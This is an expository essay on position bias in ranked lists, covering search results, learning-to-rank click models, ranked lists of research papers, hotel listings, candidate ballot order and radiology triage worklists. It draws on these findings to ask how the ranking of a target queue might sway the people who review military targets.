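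Click data suggest that many people stop at the summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 American adults through March 2025. People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary about 1% of the time. The difference held after the researchers controlled for query length and type, but questions that trigger a summary may also be easier to answer without a click.

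To address that problem, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Chrome users and hid the summaries from a random group of them. On searches that would normally show a summary, users who saw it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for those who didn't, a drop of 38%. PPC Land reports a drop of 39.8%, from a June revision of the paper. The drop occurred mainly when the summary was at the very top of the page, and it was largest for links at ranks 1 to 3.

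The top place thus still seems to have an advantage, with the AI text now taking much of what the first link used to get. These studies can't show whether people stop there because they trust the answer or because it is all they needed. None of the three changed the order of the links, so it is also unknown whether people who read on still prefer the first link to an equally good second one.

A high position doesn't guarantee clicks, either. *AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) analyzed eye-tracking records of 2,776 searches on real Google result pages. People looked at 99.7% of the top ad rows, but only 10% of clicks landed on them. The ads may have been less relevant, or people may trust a high position less when they know someone paid for it.

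### Would compulsory review remove the effect?

Making people look at every item should remove the effect of rank if rank works only through examination, but should leave some of it if trust matters too. Guan and Cutrell's counts allow a rough estimate for search. Suppose everyone had looked at the best result, and those made to look had clicked it as often as those who looked by choice. In the informational tasks, clicks on the best result at rank 4 would have risen from 17% to 19%, still far below the 89% it got at rank 1. For a navigational target at rank 8, they would have risen from 22% to 40%, closing about a third of the gap to the 78% at rank 1. The counts are very small, and people made to look might read more or less carefully, but the estimate would have to be far off for examination to explain the whole effect in the informational tasks.

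These results are good evidence that rank affects people's choices among search results by more than directing where they look. They don't establish that the rest of the effect is trust, since satisficing and the low stakes of a wrong click could produce some of it. They also don't show that this part of the effect would carry over to target review. The participants were mostly students or paid volunteers, who lost nothing by choosing badly, and they were choosing among rival results. A person who wants only one of two results that look equally good can use rank to break the tie without misjudging either. Reviewers who approve targets one by one have no such tie to break. The trustworthiness ratings that Williams-Ceci and colleagues collected are the closest these experiments come to separate judgments of each item, and rank had no measurable effect on them.

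## How large the effect is once quality is held constant

The eye-tracking studies are too small to give a reliable size for position bias. Shops and search engines have logs of millions of clicks, but counting clicks at each rank nearly always exaggerates the effect, because the better items are mostly at the top. In *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026), the click rate was 16.5% for the first product and 4.0% for the tenth. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a similar drop on a platform for one-off work shifts, where workers were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the job in sixteenth place than the one in first. The researchers call this descriptive evidence only, because nobody had randomized the order.

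Papers on arXiv, a server where scientists post new work, give an idea of how large the exaggeration can be. Its daily announcements list papers in order of submission, and some authors time their submissions to get the top place. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that the median citation count of astrophysics papers in first place was 83% higher overall and 44% higher for those that landed there by accident. About half of the apparent benefit of first place therefore came from papers whose authors had competed for it.

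The gap was wider still in *CITECHOICE* (2026), which studied how AI search agents, rather than people, choose documents to cite. The agents' citation rate fell by 42.3 percentage points from rank 1 to rank 5. When the researchers replayed searches with a document moved above a competitor, its citation rate rose by only 7.9 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate test on 56 pairs, the effect was exactly zero. The three figures come from different sets of documents, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the raw decline was clearly a poor guide to the effect of rank itself.

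### Three models of a click

To separate place from merit, researchers write down how a click comes about. The simplest version is the position-based model:

P(click on item d at rank k) = e(k) × r(d)

Here e(k) is the chance that a person examines the item at rank k, and r(d) is the relevance of item d, the chance that someone who examines it finds it worth a click. This is the earlier formula for target approval with the added assumption that rank has no further effect once a person examines the item.

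Suppose 1,000 people search for how to replace a lost passport, and the search engine always shows page X above page Y. X would suit 40% of them and Y 60%. Everyone looks at the top result, but only half look at the second.

| | Page X, rank 1 | Page Y, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, r | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of examination, e | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Clicks | 400 | 300 |
| Clicks divided by e | 400 | 600 |

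X gets more raw clicks although it is the worse page. Dividing each page's clicks by its chance of being examined gives 400 for X and 600 for Y, which is the right proportion. Each click on Y counts double because only half the people saw Y.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, proved that weighting each click by 1/e(k), where e(k) is the chance that a user examines rank k, gives correct estimates on average. Over many searches, an item's click rate is e(k) × r(d), where r(d) is the item's relevance, so dividing by e(k) leaves r(d). The proof assumes that the examination chances are correct and that every relevant item has some chance of being seen, since an item at rank 200 gets no clicks to weight if nobody looks that far down.

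To estimate the examination chances, Joachims and colleagues ran a live experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with the one at a random rank between 1 and 21. An article is equally relevant wherever it appears, so its click rate at rank 10 divided by its click rate at rank 1 gives e(10)/e(1). The lowest ratio was about 0.12, which would mean that people were about eight times as likely to examine the top rank as the least visible one. This figure is rough because they smoothed their estimates using the ordinary click rates at each rank, which partly reflect quality. Still, the ranking they trained on weighted clicks outperformed the engine's existing one.

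The cascade model describes a different kind of reader, who starts at the top, clicks the first satisfying result and stops. An item gets a click only if everything above it has failed to satisfy:

P(click at rank k) = rₖ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₖ₋₁)

In this formula, r₁ is the relevance of the item at rank 1, r₂ that of the item at rank 2, and so on. Page Y, just below X, would get a click from 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 36% of searchers. If X suited 90% of searchers instead of 40%, Y would get a click from only 6%. In the position-based model, Y would get a click from 30% in both cases, because the quality of the page above it has no effect.

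Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested four explanations of position bias by changing the order of results on a major search engine and recording how the clicks changed. The cascade model explained the clicks best, at least for the early ranks. A simple decline in attention down the page didn't explain them well, nor did the idea that some users click the top result whatever it is.

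Much of the position bias near the top of a search page may therefore come from people stopping once they are satisfied. A reviewer who must judge every target has no reason to stop after approving one. But a team that needs thirty targets for tomorrow, and reads down the queue until it has them, would behave much like the reader in the cascade model.

Neither model has room for someone who looks at a poor result and clicks it because it is at the top. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, analyzed a model of trust bias that does:

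P(click on item d at rank k) = e(k) × [h(k) × r(d) + f(k) × (1 − r(d))]

h(k) is the chance that a person who has examined a relevant item at rank k thinks it is relevant, and f(k) is the same chance for an irrelevant item. If people trust the ranking, f is higher at the top.

In the earlier example of the two passport pages, suppose everyone who sees a suitable page clicks it, but so do half of those for whom the top page is useless. If nobody makes this mistake at rank 2, X now gets 700 clicks, 300 of them mistakes, while Y still gets 300. Weighting the clicks by examination gives X 700 and Y 600, so the worse page stays ahead.

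Giving clicks at rank 1 a smaller weight would not solve the problem. A weight of 4/7 would bring X down to the correct 400, but a page that suited nobody would get 500 clicks at rank 1, and the same weight would leave it with 286 when it should have none. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no method that only reweights clicks can remove trust bias in general. Their method also subtracts the mistaken clicks. X has a click rate of 0.7, and a page that suited nobody would have a rate of 0.5 at the same rank. Subtracting 0.5 from 0.7 and dividing the remaining 0.2 by 1 − 0.5 gives 0.4, which is X's true relevance.

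The same difficulty would arise with target approvals. If reviewers trust the ranking, correcting the approval rates would require knowing both which files they opened and how often they approve a bad target at each rank.

### When clicks set the next ranking

Search engines and recommender systems often learn from clicks, so an early mistake can persist. If the engine in the first version of the passport example reorders its results by raw clicks, X stays on top with 400 clicks to 300, and the next day's clicks come out the same way. If Y had started on top, it would have stayed there with 600 clicks to 200. Each order produces data that seem to confirm it. More data only makes the mistake look better supported, since after ten days X leads by 4,000 to 3,000.

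Joachims and colleagues found similar results in simulations where they knew the true relevance of each item. A method that used unweighted clicks hardly improved as the clicks accumulated, while the weighted method approached the quality of a ranking trained on complete human ratings. With little data, though, the unweighted method was better, because large weights magnify the noise in the few clicks at low ranks. Anyone applying the correction to a small set of approvals could have the same problem.

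Recent work on recommender systems treats the feedback loop as a central problem. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which learning from clicks amplifies both position bias and popularity bias, the tendency of a system to overrate items that already have many clicks. According to *Beyond Exposure* (2026), the loop can also affect the income of people whose work or goods the system ranks. The loop starts from an ambiguity in the data, since an item without a click may be irrelevant or just unseen.

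Most corrections depend on good estimates of how likely each position is to be examined, which are hard to get without experiments. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) presents a method that instead uses the residuals of the ranking process, the part of the ranking that a statistical model can't explain, as a source of variation in position. The method outperformed earlier corrections on benchmark and industrial data.

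A target queue could develop the same loop if its software learned from approvals. If staff only got through the top of the queue, they would approve targets of the kinds the software already favored and give few verdicts on the rest. It is unclear whether any armed force trains its software this way. Separate verdicts on each file would at least remove the ambiguity in click data, where an unclicked result may have been rejected or never seen, provided the system recorded rejected files differently from unopened ones.

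### Shuffled recommendations and lists of new papers

Shuffling a list is the most direct way to hold merit constant. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) examined a service that recommends research articles in lists of six to users of Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a reference manager. Over five months in 2017, the service made about 10 million recommendations and shuffled roughly half of them within their lists.

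In the shuffled lists on Sowiport, people clicked the top recommendation 0.189% of the time, 53% more often than the average position (0.123%). On JabRef, they clicked the top recommendation 1.276% of the time, 87% more often than the average position (0.683%). The click rates are low because most people ignored the recommendations.

On Sowiport, the article that the software rated most relevant still got on average 29% more clicks than was usual for its position. Being at the top thus increased clicks more than being the best of the six, at least by the software's own measure of quality. The service also recommended some articles drawn at random from the whole collection, and Sowiport users clicked those about a tenth as often as the ordinary recommendations. So rank had a large effect among reasonably suitable articles, but people mostly ignored irrelevant ones. The entries in a target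 queue have presumably all passed some filter, which would make them more like the ordinary recommendations.

Some smaller experiments had different results. Collins and colleagues cite one in which place had no effect on clicks, and another in which an item's appeal mattered more than its place when the researchers encouraged people to examine the list closely. The second result suggests that careful review may reduce position bias.

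Expert readers don't seem to be much less susceptible to position bias than others. Every Monday the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In 2013 and 2014 the average list had about 20 papers. Their order depended on when staff had finished checking each one, and it had no significant relation to signs of quality such as a highly cited author. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues compared papers announced in the same week and found that the first paper on the list got about 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The citation figure has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points either way.

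Subscribers with academic email addresses were only slightly less affected. In the analysis that allowed for a gradual decline down the list, the first paper's advantage in views was about 28% among these subscribers and 34% among all readers. Its advantage in downloads was 26% and 31%. Academic addresses are an imperfect measure of expertise because students have them too, but the difference would probably be much larger if professional knowledge protected readers well from position bias.

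Trust in the ranking is an unlikely reason for the NBER result, since the organization wasn't claiming to put the best papers first. Views declined steadily by about 1% per place, as fatigue or satisficing should cause them to, but the first paper did far better than that decline would predict, and the second had no significant advantage. Feenberg and colleagues think that busy readers skim the list and notice a few prominent places. The advantage of first place was 39% of views on lists of more than 20 papers and 30% on shorter ones, which suggests that length makes people more selective. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

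The last paper on the NBER list also gained, with about 16% more views and 23% more downloads. The last papers on the arXiv lists had a similar gain, possibly because many readers saw them first. According to *Last but not Least* (2010), many people, including about 85% of web readers in computer science, read those lists on a web page that showed them in reverse order.

### Hotels in random order

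Unlike these lists, data from the online travel agency Expedia show what happens after someone has opened an item and has to make a costly decision about it. Between November 2012 and June 2013, Expedia listed suitable hotels in random order for about 30% of the searches in the data set. Users could see each hotel's price, star rating and review score on the list, but had to click through to a details page before they could book. The economist Raluca Ursu analyzed these data in 2018 and concluded that rank affected which hotels people clicked, but not whether they booked a hotel once they had clicked it.

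*Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022) gives figures for 51,510 of the randomly ordered searches that can be used to check that conclusion. The average list had 26 hotels. Users clicked on an average of 1.14 hotels per search, and about 8% of searches ended in a booking. For each place further down the list, a hotel's chance of a click fell by 0.186 percentage points and its chance of a booking by 0.0116 points. Moving down ten places would therefore lower a hotel's chance of a click by 1.9 points, compared with an average click rate of about 4.3%, and its chance of a booking by 0.12 points, compared with an average booking rate of about 0.3%.

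If rank affects bookings only by bringing clicks, each click lost by moving down should reduce bookings by about the number an average click produces. An average click produced 0.08 / 1.14 = 0.07 bookings, and each click lost by moving down reduced bookings by 0.0116 / 0.186 = 0.06. If a high rank had also made people more likely to book a hotel after reading its details, the reduction per lost click should have been clearly larger than 0.07. It was slightly smaller, so Greminger's figures support Ursu's conclusion.

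Greminger's main finding is that attractive hotels lose more clicks from being ranked lower. Moving down one place cost an unappealing hotel about 0.08 points of clicks. The loss was twice as large for a typical hotel and more than three times as large for a very appealing one. The position-based formula predicts this, because a good hotel loses more clicks than a bad one each time a user doesn't look at it. If users had simply clicked whatever was on top, all hotels would have lost the same amount.

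Greminger explains the effect with a model in which people stop scrolling before they reach the lower hotels, and the model reproduces the observed pattern well. But the people in the model stop partly because they expect hotels to get worse further down, so trust in the ranking is still part of the explanation.

The Expedia result favors the attention explanation over the judgment one. Rank changed how often people opened a hotel's page but had no visible effect on whether they then booked. Opening the page corresponds to opening a target's folder, and booking to approving the target. If target reviewers behaved the same way, low-ranked targets would miss approval because nobody had opened their folders, and compulsory review would remove most of the effect. That would support the capacity view, and also the review view wherever staff have time to carry out the compulsory reviews.

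There are two reasons for caution. First, Expedia randomized the hotels but not the people who clicked them. Someone who clicks the hotel at rank 25 has probably scrolled past two dozen others, and may be keener to book than someone who clicks the first. This could hide a real tendency to trust the top hotels. In *User Browsing Models*, Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010) found that such differences between people can be large. They studied searches in which a user had clicked an ad further down the page, and so had almost certainly passed the ad in question. Allowing for each ad's usual click rate, users clicked it 2.69 times as often if they had also clicked an ad above it. Second, the Expedia data set leaves out searches without any click and contains too many with bookings, which makes the comparison less exact.

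The other problem is that people judge hotels before they click. A user who reads a hotel's price and rating and moves on has rejected it, but the Expedia data don't record what people looked at. Rank may have influenced those quick rejections, just as Guan and Cutrell's participants often saw the best search result and passed it over. The two findings are compatible if rank influences people while they judge from a few lines of text, but not once they have read the details and are about to spend money. A reviewer who approves targets from a one-line summary could then be influenced by rank even after looking at every target's summary.

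## Why order matters more when information and time are short

A ballot shows voters each candidate's name, sometimes with a party or an occupation, and has no link to further details. Voters decide from that and whatever they already know. The same person may know a lot about the candidates for president and nothing about those for the water board, so a single ballot can show how the effect of rank changes with information. Ballots are also unusually good evidence because many jurisdictions order candidates by lot or by rotation, regardless of merit.

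### How a lottery isolates the effect of rank

Alphabetical ballots can't isolate the effect of order, because the candidates listed first also have names from early in the alphabet. People tend to like their own initials, and more people have surnames from the first half of the alphabet than from the second, so these candidates may gain votes from their names as well as their position. In the 1996–97 telephone book for Columbus, Ohio, surnames from the first half filled 655 pages and the rest filled 374. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, give this as one reason to distrust most of the 24 earlier studies they reviewed.

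Ohio rotates the names from one precinct, or small voting area, to the next. With three candidates, voters in the first precinct see the order A, B, C, those in the second see B, C, A, and those in the third see C, A, B. Then the cycle starts again. The effect of rank on candidate A is

A's average vote share where A is first − A's average vote share where A is last

Candidate A is the same person in every precinct, so A's name and merit can't explain a difference in A's vote between groups of precincts, as long as the groups are alike. To check this, Miller and Krosnick compared the groups on registration, turnout and votes cast. Of 159 tests, 2 showed a significant difference, fewer than the 8 that chance alone could have produced.

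For each election, California officials draw the 26 letters from a container and use the resulting alphabet to order candidates on the ballot. The California Secretary of State's *Results of Randomized Alphabet Drawing for November 4, 2025, Local Elections* (2025) lists I first and A twenty-fifth, so a candidate called Ibarra would have been near the top of the ballot and one called Adams near the bottom. The drawing takes place after the deadline for entering a race, so nobody can use the order to decide whether to run.

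For statewide offices, California then rotates the names through its 80 assembly districts. But in a city council or school board race, every voter sees the same order, so researchers have to compare first-listed candidates with others across thousands of races. They must also account for the number of candidates. Half the candidates in two-person races are listed first, but only a tenth of those in ten-person races are, so first-listed candidates have fewer rivals on average. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) reports a raw gap of 10 percentage points of the vote between first-listed and other candidates, which shrank to about 1.5 points when the researchers compared races with the same number of candidates.

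### From no effect to ten points

Miller and Krosnick analyzed 118 races in Ohio's three largest counties in 1992. Candidate order had a statistically significant effect in 48% of them, nearly always in favor of the candidate listed first. The significant differences between first and last place averaged 2.3 percentage points, which overstates the typical effect because it leaves out the races in which order made little difference. Four of the 118 races could have had a different winner if every voter had seen the same order.

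The effect of name order was about 1.3 points smaller when the ballot showed the candidates' parties, and about 1.6 points smaller in the races with the most newspaper coverage than in those with the least. In the five races that were on the ballot in all three counties, the average effect was 3.7 points in Franklin County but 1.7 and 1.1 in the other two. Voters in the Franklin area had less education, which Miller and Krosnick consider the most likely explanation, though three counties are too few to establish it.

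Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, found a sharper contrast in 80 statewide California races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, Democrats listed first gained 0.05 points and Republicans listed first lost 0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. In primaries, where all the candidates on a party's list share a party label, Democrats listed first gained 1.9 points and Republicans 2.2.

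Local elections provide much more data. Freeder and colleagues studied 29,076 of them in California between 1995 and 2021. Being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points and the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points. The chance of winning rises more than the vote share because a small gain can decide a close race. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, found a similar effect in 7,846 city council and school board races. First-listed candidates won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order made no difference. By this estimate, being listed first wins candidates about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise lose.

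Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, also found a gain of 1.5 points in about 23,000 California contests. The three studies draw on the same state archive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But the archive covers a wide range of offices, and the gain varied greatly by office. It was near zero for mayors and about 4 points for public finance officers.

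The largest average gains from being listed first come from party primaries elsewhere. In *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, Koppell and Steen found that first place helped candidates in 71 of 79 contests in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary. In Darren Grant's study of the 2014 Texas primaries, every candidate did better in first place. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021) used Grant's figures in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* to calculate an average gain of 5.3 points and a maximum of 10.5.

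| Contest | Average gain from first place (percentage points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Major-party candidates in statewide general elections, California | about 0 | Ho and Imai |
| Mayor, California | about 0 | Firoozi and Carney |
| City council, California | 1.3 | Firoozi and Carney |
| Major-party candidates in statewide primaries, California | 1.9 to 2.2 | Ho and Imai |
| School board, California | 2.0 | Firoozi and Carney |
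| Public finance officers, California | about 4 | Firoozi and Carney |
| Party primaries, Texas, 2014 | 5.3 | MacInnis and colleagues |

Most of these effects are small compared with those on clicks. The average candidate in Firoozi and Carney's data had about 27% of the vote, so a gain of 1.5 points means about 6% more votes, whereas the top recommendation on Sowiport got 53% more clicks. Even in local races, most voters evidently choose for some reason other than the order of the names.

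### The dispute over Bush's nine points

One estimate doesn't fit this pattern. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy calculated that in the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush's vote share in California was 9.5 percentage points higher where his name came first than where it came last. If that is right, name order swayed many voters even after a long and heavily reported campaign, and better information would do little to reduce the effect.

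Ho and Imai think Bush's 9.5-point gain from being listed first rather than last was an accident of the lottery. California held one drawing for the whole state and then rotated the names through the districts in a fixed sequence. With seven candidates, Bush came first in only 11 or 12 of the 80 districts, and if those happened to be conservative, he would have done well there whatever the order. Ho and Imai found that the share of registered Republicans varied with Bush's ballot position in almost the same way as his vote did. Ballot order can't have affected registration, because voters had registered before the election. The same method also showed Al Gore losing 4.5 points from being first. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other places, Bush's gain fell to about 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

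MacInnis, Miller, Krosnick and their colleagues reply that Ho and Imai's data contained many entry errors and that their analysis did not control for party registration. They cite *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, in which Pasek and colleagues corrected both problems and found that more than 93% of 402 candidates in California general elections did better when listed first.

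This is a reasonable objection to the claim that order has no effect on major candidates, but it doesn't support the 9.5-point figure, which Ho and Imai attribute to differences in party registration. The 93% also doesn't measure the size of the gains, because a candidate who gained a tenth of a point counts as much as one who gained ten.

An effect of 1 or 2 points seems more likely. Ohio State University's *New Research Shows Candidate Name Order Will Matter in California Recall Election* reports that Bush also got more votes when listed first in Ohio and North Dakota, and the MIT Election Lab puts the effect outside California at just under 2 points. In New Hampshire in 2016, MacInnis and colleagues found that being listed first gained Donald Trump 1.7 points and Hillary Clinton 1.5. The campaign committees of two New Hampshire politicians, one of them a co-author, had paid Miller and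 Krosnick, so an independent replication would be welcome. If the result holds, fame and party labels reduce the effect of order but don't always remove it.

### Why would a voter stop at the first name?

Miller and Krosnick offer two explanations. The simpler one is satisficing, an idea they take from the economist Herbert Simon. Voters who feel a civic duty to vote in every race, but know nothing about some of them, may choose the first name listed because they see no reason to reject it. Simon's idea applies best when a mistake would do the chooser little harm.

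The other explanation applies to voters who know something about the candidates. People usually evaluate an option by searching their memory for reasons to choose it. They tire as they go down the list, so they think of more reasons in favor of the early candidates. If they can think only of reasons against the candidates, the same fatigue should hurt the early names and help the last one.

Firoozi and Carney favor rational inattention, the theory that people spend effort on information only where they expect it to pay. Ho and Imai's model of voting follows similar logic. A voter reads about one more candidate if

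p × b > c

where p is the chance that this one vote decides the election, b is the expected benefit of finding a better candidate, and c is the effort of reading. Suppose a public-spirited voter would consider the benefit worth 10,000 hours of work, but the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 100,000. Reading on is then worth 0.1 hours, or six minutes. A voter who needs ten minutes to learn about the next candidate would be right to stop.

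Satisficing and rational inattention often lead to the same behavior, but a satisficer's standard is fixed, whereas a rationally inattentive voter reads further when the office matters more or information is easier to get. Firoozi and Carney found that being listed first was worth 0.9 points in county races, 1.2 in city races and 2.0 in special districts, the small bodies that run services such as water supply. They also used Google searches to measure public interest in each type of office. The predicted gain fell from 2.3 points for the least-searched type of office to about zero for the most-searched.

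That fits rational inattention but doesn't prove it, because the lottery randomized only the candidates' places, not the offices people voted on. People may know more about candidates for mayor without trying to find out, because newspapers write about them.

Meredith and Salant tested satisficing more directly. Many of their races filled several seats. Suppose eight people are running for three seats on a school board, and a voter with three votes goes down the list and picks the first three acceptable names. This voter will always have a vote left for the second name, so the first and second candidates should do equally well. But second-listed candidates were about 7 points less likely to win than first-listed ones. The test assumes that voters know they have several votes, but satisficing with a fixed standard doesn't explain the whole effect.

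Rational inattention doesn't readily explain such a large gap between the top two names either. Firoozi and Carney found the same jump in races with at least three candidates, where first place added 1.4 points and each further step down the list subtracted only 0.05. The first paper on the NBER's weekly list had a similar advantage that the second did not share. Being first seems to matter in itself. MacInnis and colleagues mention the possibility that people lean toward the first option even when told to choose at random.

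They also suggest that order could sway well-informed people. A voter who has found strong reasons for and against both candidates may be as undecided as one who knows nothing. Such a voter may choose based on the candidates' order, and more information wouldn't help.

### What happens when the first name looks qualified

California ballots show each candidate's occupation, which gives voters a quick signal of quality. Firoozi and Carney found that challengers gained 0.9 points from being listed first, while incumbents gained 2.9. In school elections, most candidates gained 1.7 points, while those who described themselves as educators gained 3.0. City officials running for city council gained 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for their rivals. The pattern also held for educators and city officials in races without an incumbent, so it doesn't come only from familiarity with the person in office.

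Firoozi and Carney conclude that many voters go down the list until they reach someone who looks qualified. That would be satisficing with a low standard rather than none, and it means rank and apparent merit can reinforce each other. The size of the difference is uncertain, however, because Freeder and colleagues used much the same records and found a gain of at least 1.3 points even when they left out incumbents, compared with Firoozi and Carney's 0.9.

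### Do knowledge, shorter lists and more time help?

Experiments can vary what voters know while keeping everything else the same. Miller and Krosnick describe a 1974 experiment by Coombs, Peters and Strom in which people who knew nothing about two candidates strongly favored the first one. The bias was much weaker when the researchers told them the candidates' parties and standing in the polls. *Moderators of Candidate Name‐Order Effects in Elections* describes a larger test in a national internet survey. Participants read about the policy positions of two invented candidates, whose order varied, and then voted. Order mattered more when they had less information.

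These results agree with those from real elections, so the claim that information reduces the effect is well supported. The evidence that longer lists increase the effect is weaker. Ho and Imai, and Meredith and Salant, found larger effects in races with more candidates. In Firoozi and Carney's data, first place was worth 1.0 points on lists of three or four names and 1.4 on longer ones. But the lottery doesn't set the number of names, so long lists might attract different kinds of candidates.

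The evidence on time is the weakest. None of these researchers timed voters or gave some of them a deadline. The closest thing to a test with ample time is the American Anthropological Association's 1951 election, held by mail. Members could take as long as they liked to learn about the candidates, and the sociologist David Gold found no effect of order. But the members were also choosing among people in their own profession, so it is unclear whether time or knowledge made the difference.

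Studies conflict on whether order matters more on long ballots, which should tire voters and leave them less time for each race. In Freeder and colleagues' data, being listed first gained candidates 1.1 points when local elections had their own date and 1.5 points when they coincided with a presidential election, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Meredith and Salant found no difference in the effect between local races that coincided with statewide general elections and those that didn't. In Ohio, the effect was 1.8 points smaller at the end of the ballot than at the beginning, the opposite of what Miller and Krosnick had expected. They suggest that tired voters may have started choosing at random. In a 1975 simulated election, the effect was weaker for races near the start of the ballot.

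### Ballots on which the last name gained, or nobody did

First place is not always the best. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, found little systematic evidence of an order effect in California's 1998 general election. According to the MIT Election Lab, last-listed candidates in their study gained votes as often as first-listed ones. In two Ohio races with two candidates each, the second-listed candidate had a significant advantage, of 0.9 points in one and 2.0 in the other. Firoozi and Carney found that last place gained 0.6 points on lists of five or more names but nothing measurable on shorter ones. In Meredith and Salant's data, candidates in the middle lost most, winning 2.5 points less often than they should have.

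The political scientist Robert Darcy found no clear effect of ballot order in two Colorado counties in 1984. Of 22 candidates in two-person races, 12 did better when listed first, about what chance would produce. Those ballots put each party's candidates in a single column, which made it easy to vote by party. But New Hampshire has used the same kind of ballot, and MacInnis and colleagues found that candidates there usually did better when listed first, so the column layout alone doesn't seem to remove the effect.

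Miller and Krosnick report that in experiments people tend to choose early options when they read a list but late ones when they hear it. If planners brief the joint force commander on the draft target list aloud, the last targets could therefore have the advantage, and a researcher would need to record both the spoken order and the order on the page.

### How far a target reviewer resembles a voter

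A reviewer with a long queue and thin files is in some ways like a voter facing a list of unknown judges. If a file contains only a building type, a location and a confidence score, the reviewer may have little to go on except the software's recommendation. Rank would also mean more to the reviewer, who has reason to think that a high place reflects a target's value, than to a California voter who knows that a lottery set the ballot order.

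A single vote almost never decides an election, but a reviewer's approval may decide whether a strike goes ahead, so p in the formula is far closer to 1 for the reviewer. Rational inattention therefore predicts that a conscientious reviewer would read much more carefully than a voter, provided there is time. A reviewer who doesn't have time to read everything properly would have to prioritize, and might reasonably focus mostly on the targets that the software ranks highest.

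In Miller and Krosnick's account, order most influences voters who feel obliged to choose without knowing enough. A reviewer who must approve or reject every file by the end of a shift would be in a similar position, while one who can send a file back for lack of evidence is more like a voter who is free to skip a race.

Legal training might even reverse the effect. Voters mostly look for reasons to choose a candidate, but a lawyer checking a target should look for reasons to reject it, such as signs that a building has become a school. Miller and Krosnick's theory therefore predicts that a lawyer who tires while working down the queue will approve fewer targets at the top than further down.

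A legal standard also makes simple satisficing less of a problem. Meredith and Salant point out that satisficing voters who don't use up their votes have considered every name, so order should not affect their choices.

Firoozi and Carney found that first place helped candidates who already looked qualified. A high rank could likewise make reviewers more likely to approve a target that looks convincing at a glance, such as a building that the software has labeled a headquarters. Such files may be the most worrying, since a commander may accept more civilian harm to hit a headquarters. A reviewer who too quickly accepts a wrong headquarters label could therefore do more damage than one who makes a mistake about a lesser target.

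## Radiology worklists, where every case is read and only the order changes

Radiologists resemble target reviewers more closely than voters do, because they are trained professionals who are accountable for their mistakes and judge each scan separately. Many hospitals now also let software change the order in which radiologists see the scans.

A worklist is the queue of cases waiting for a professional. Radiologists traditionally read scans in order of arrival, apart from emergencies. Triage software checks each new scan for signs of a disease, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspicious scans ahead of the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 such products, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Most look for a single disease, so a hospital may run several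 at once. It can then treat all flagged scans as one group or put the most urgent disease first. Within a group, scans stay in order of arrival, so the list is much coarser than a ranking of targets from 1 to 200.

### Who waits when a scan jumps the queue

Suppose ten scans are waiting, numbered in order of arrival, and one radiologist takes six minutes to read each. Scans 3, 6 and 9 show disease. The software flags 6 and 9, misses 3 and wrongly flags 10, so the radiologist reads 6, 9 and 10 first, then the rest in order, starting with 1, 2 and 3.

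Scan 6 now waits 0 minutes instead of 30, and scan 9 waits 6 instead of 48. Scan 10, which is healthy, is read 42 minutes sooner. Scan 3 is diseased and waits 30 minutes instead of 12. The three flagged scans wait a total of 114 minutes less and the other seven wait 114 minutes more, so the average wait is 27 minutes in either order. Reordering a fixed set of scans that take equally long to read shifts waiting time from some patients to others without reducing the total.

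In a real hospital, new scans keep arriving, and each newly flagged one also goes ahead of scan 3. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, give formulas for the resulting delays. In the simplest case, a single radiologist finishes the scan in hand before turning to a flagged one, and flagged and unflagged scans take equally long on average. The average waits are then

without software: ρS / (1 − ρ)

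flagged scans: ρS / (1 − ρ₊)

unflagged scans: ρS / [(1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)]

Here S is the average reading time, ρ is the share of the radiologist's time spent on all scans, and ρ₊ is the share spent on flagged scans. The table shows the formulas' results for a reading time of 30 minutes, with one scan in five flagged.

| Share of the radiologist's time taken up | Wait without software (minutes) | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
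|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 17 | 33 |
| 80% | 120 | 29 | 143 |
| 95% | 570 | 35 | 704 |

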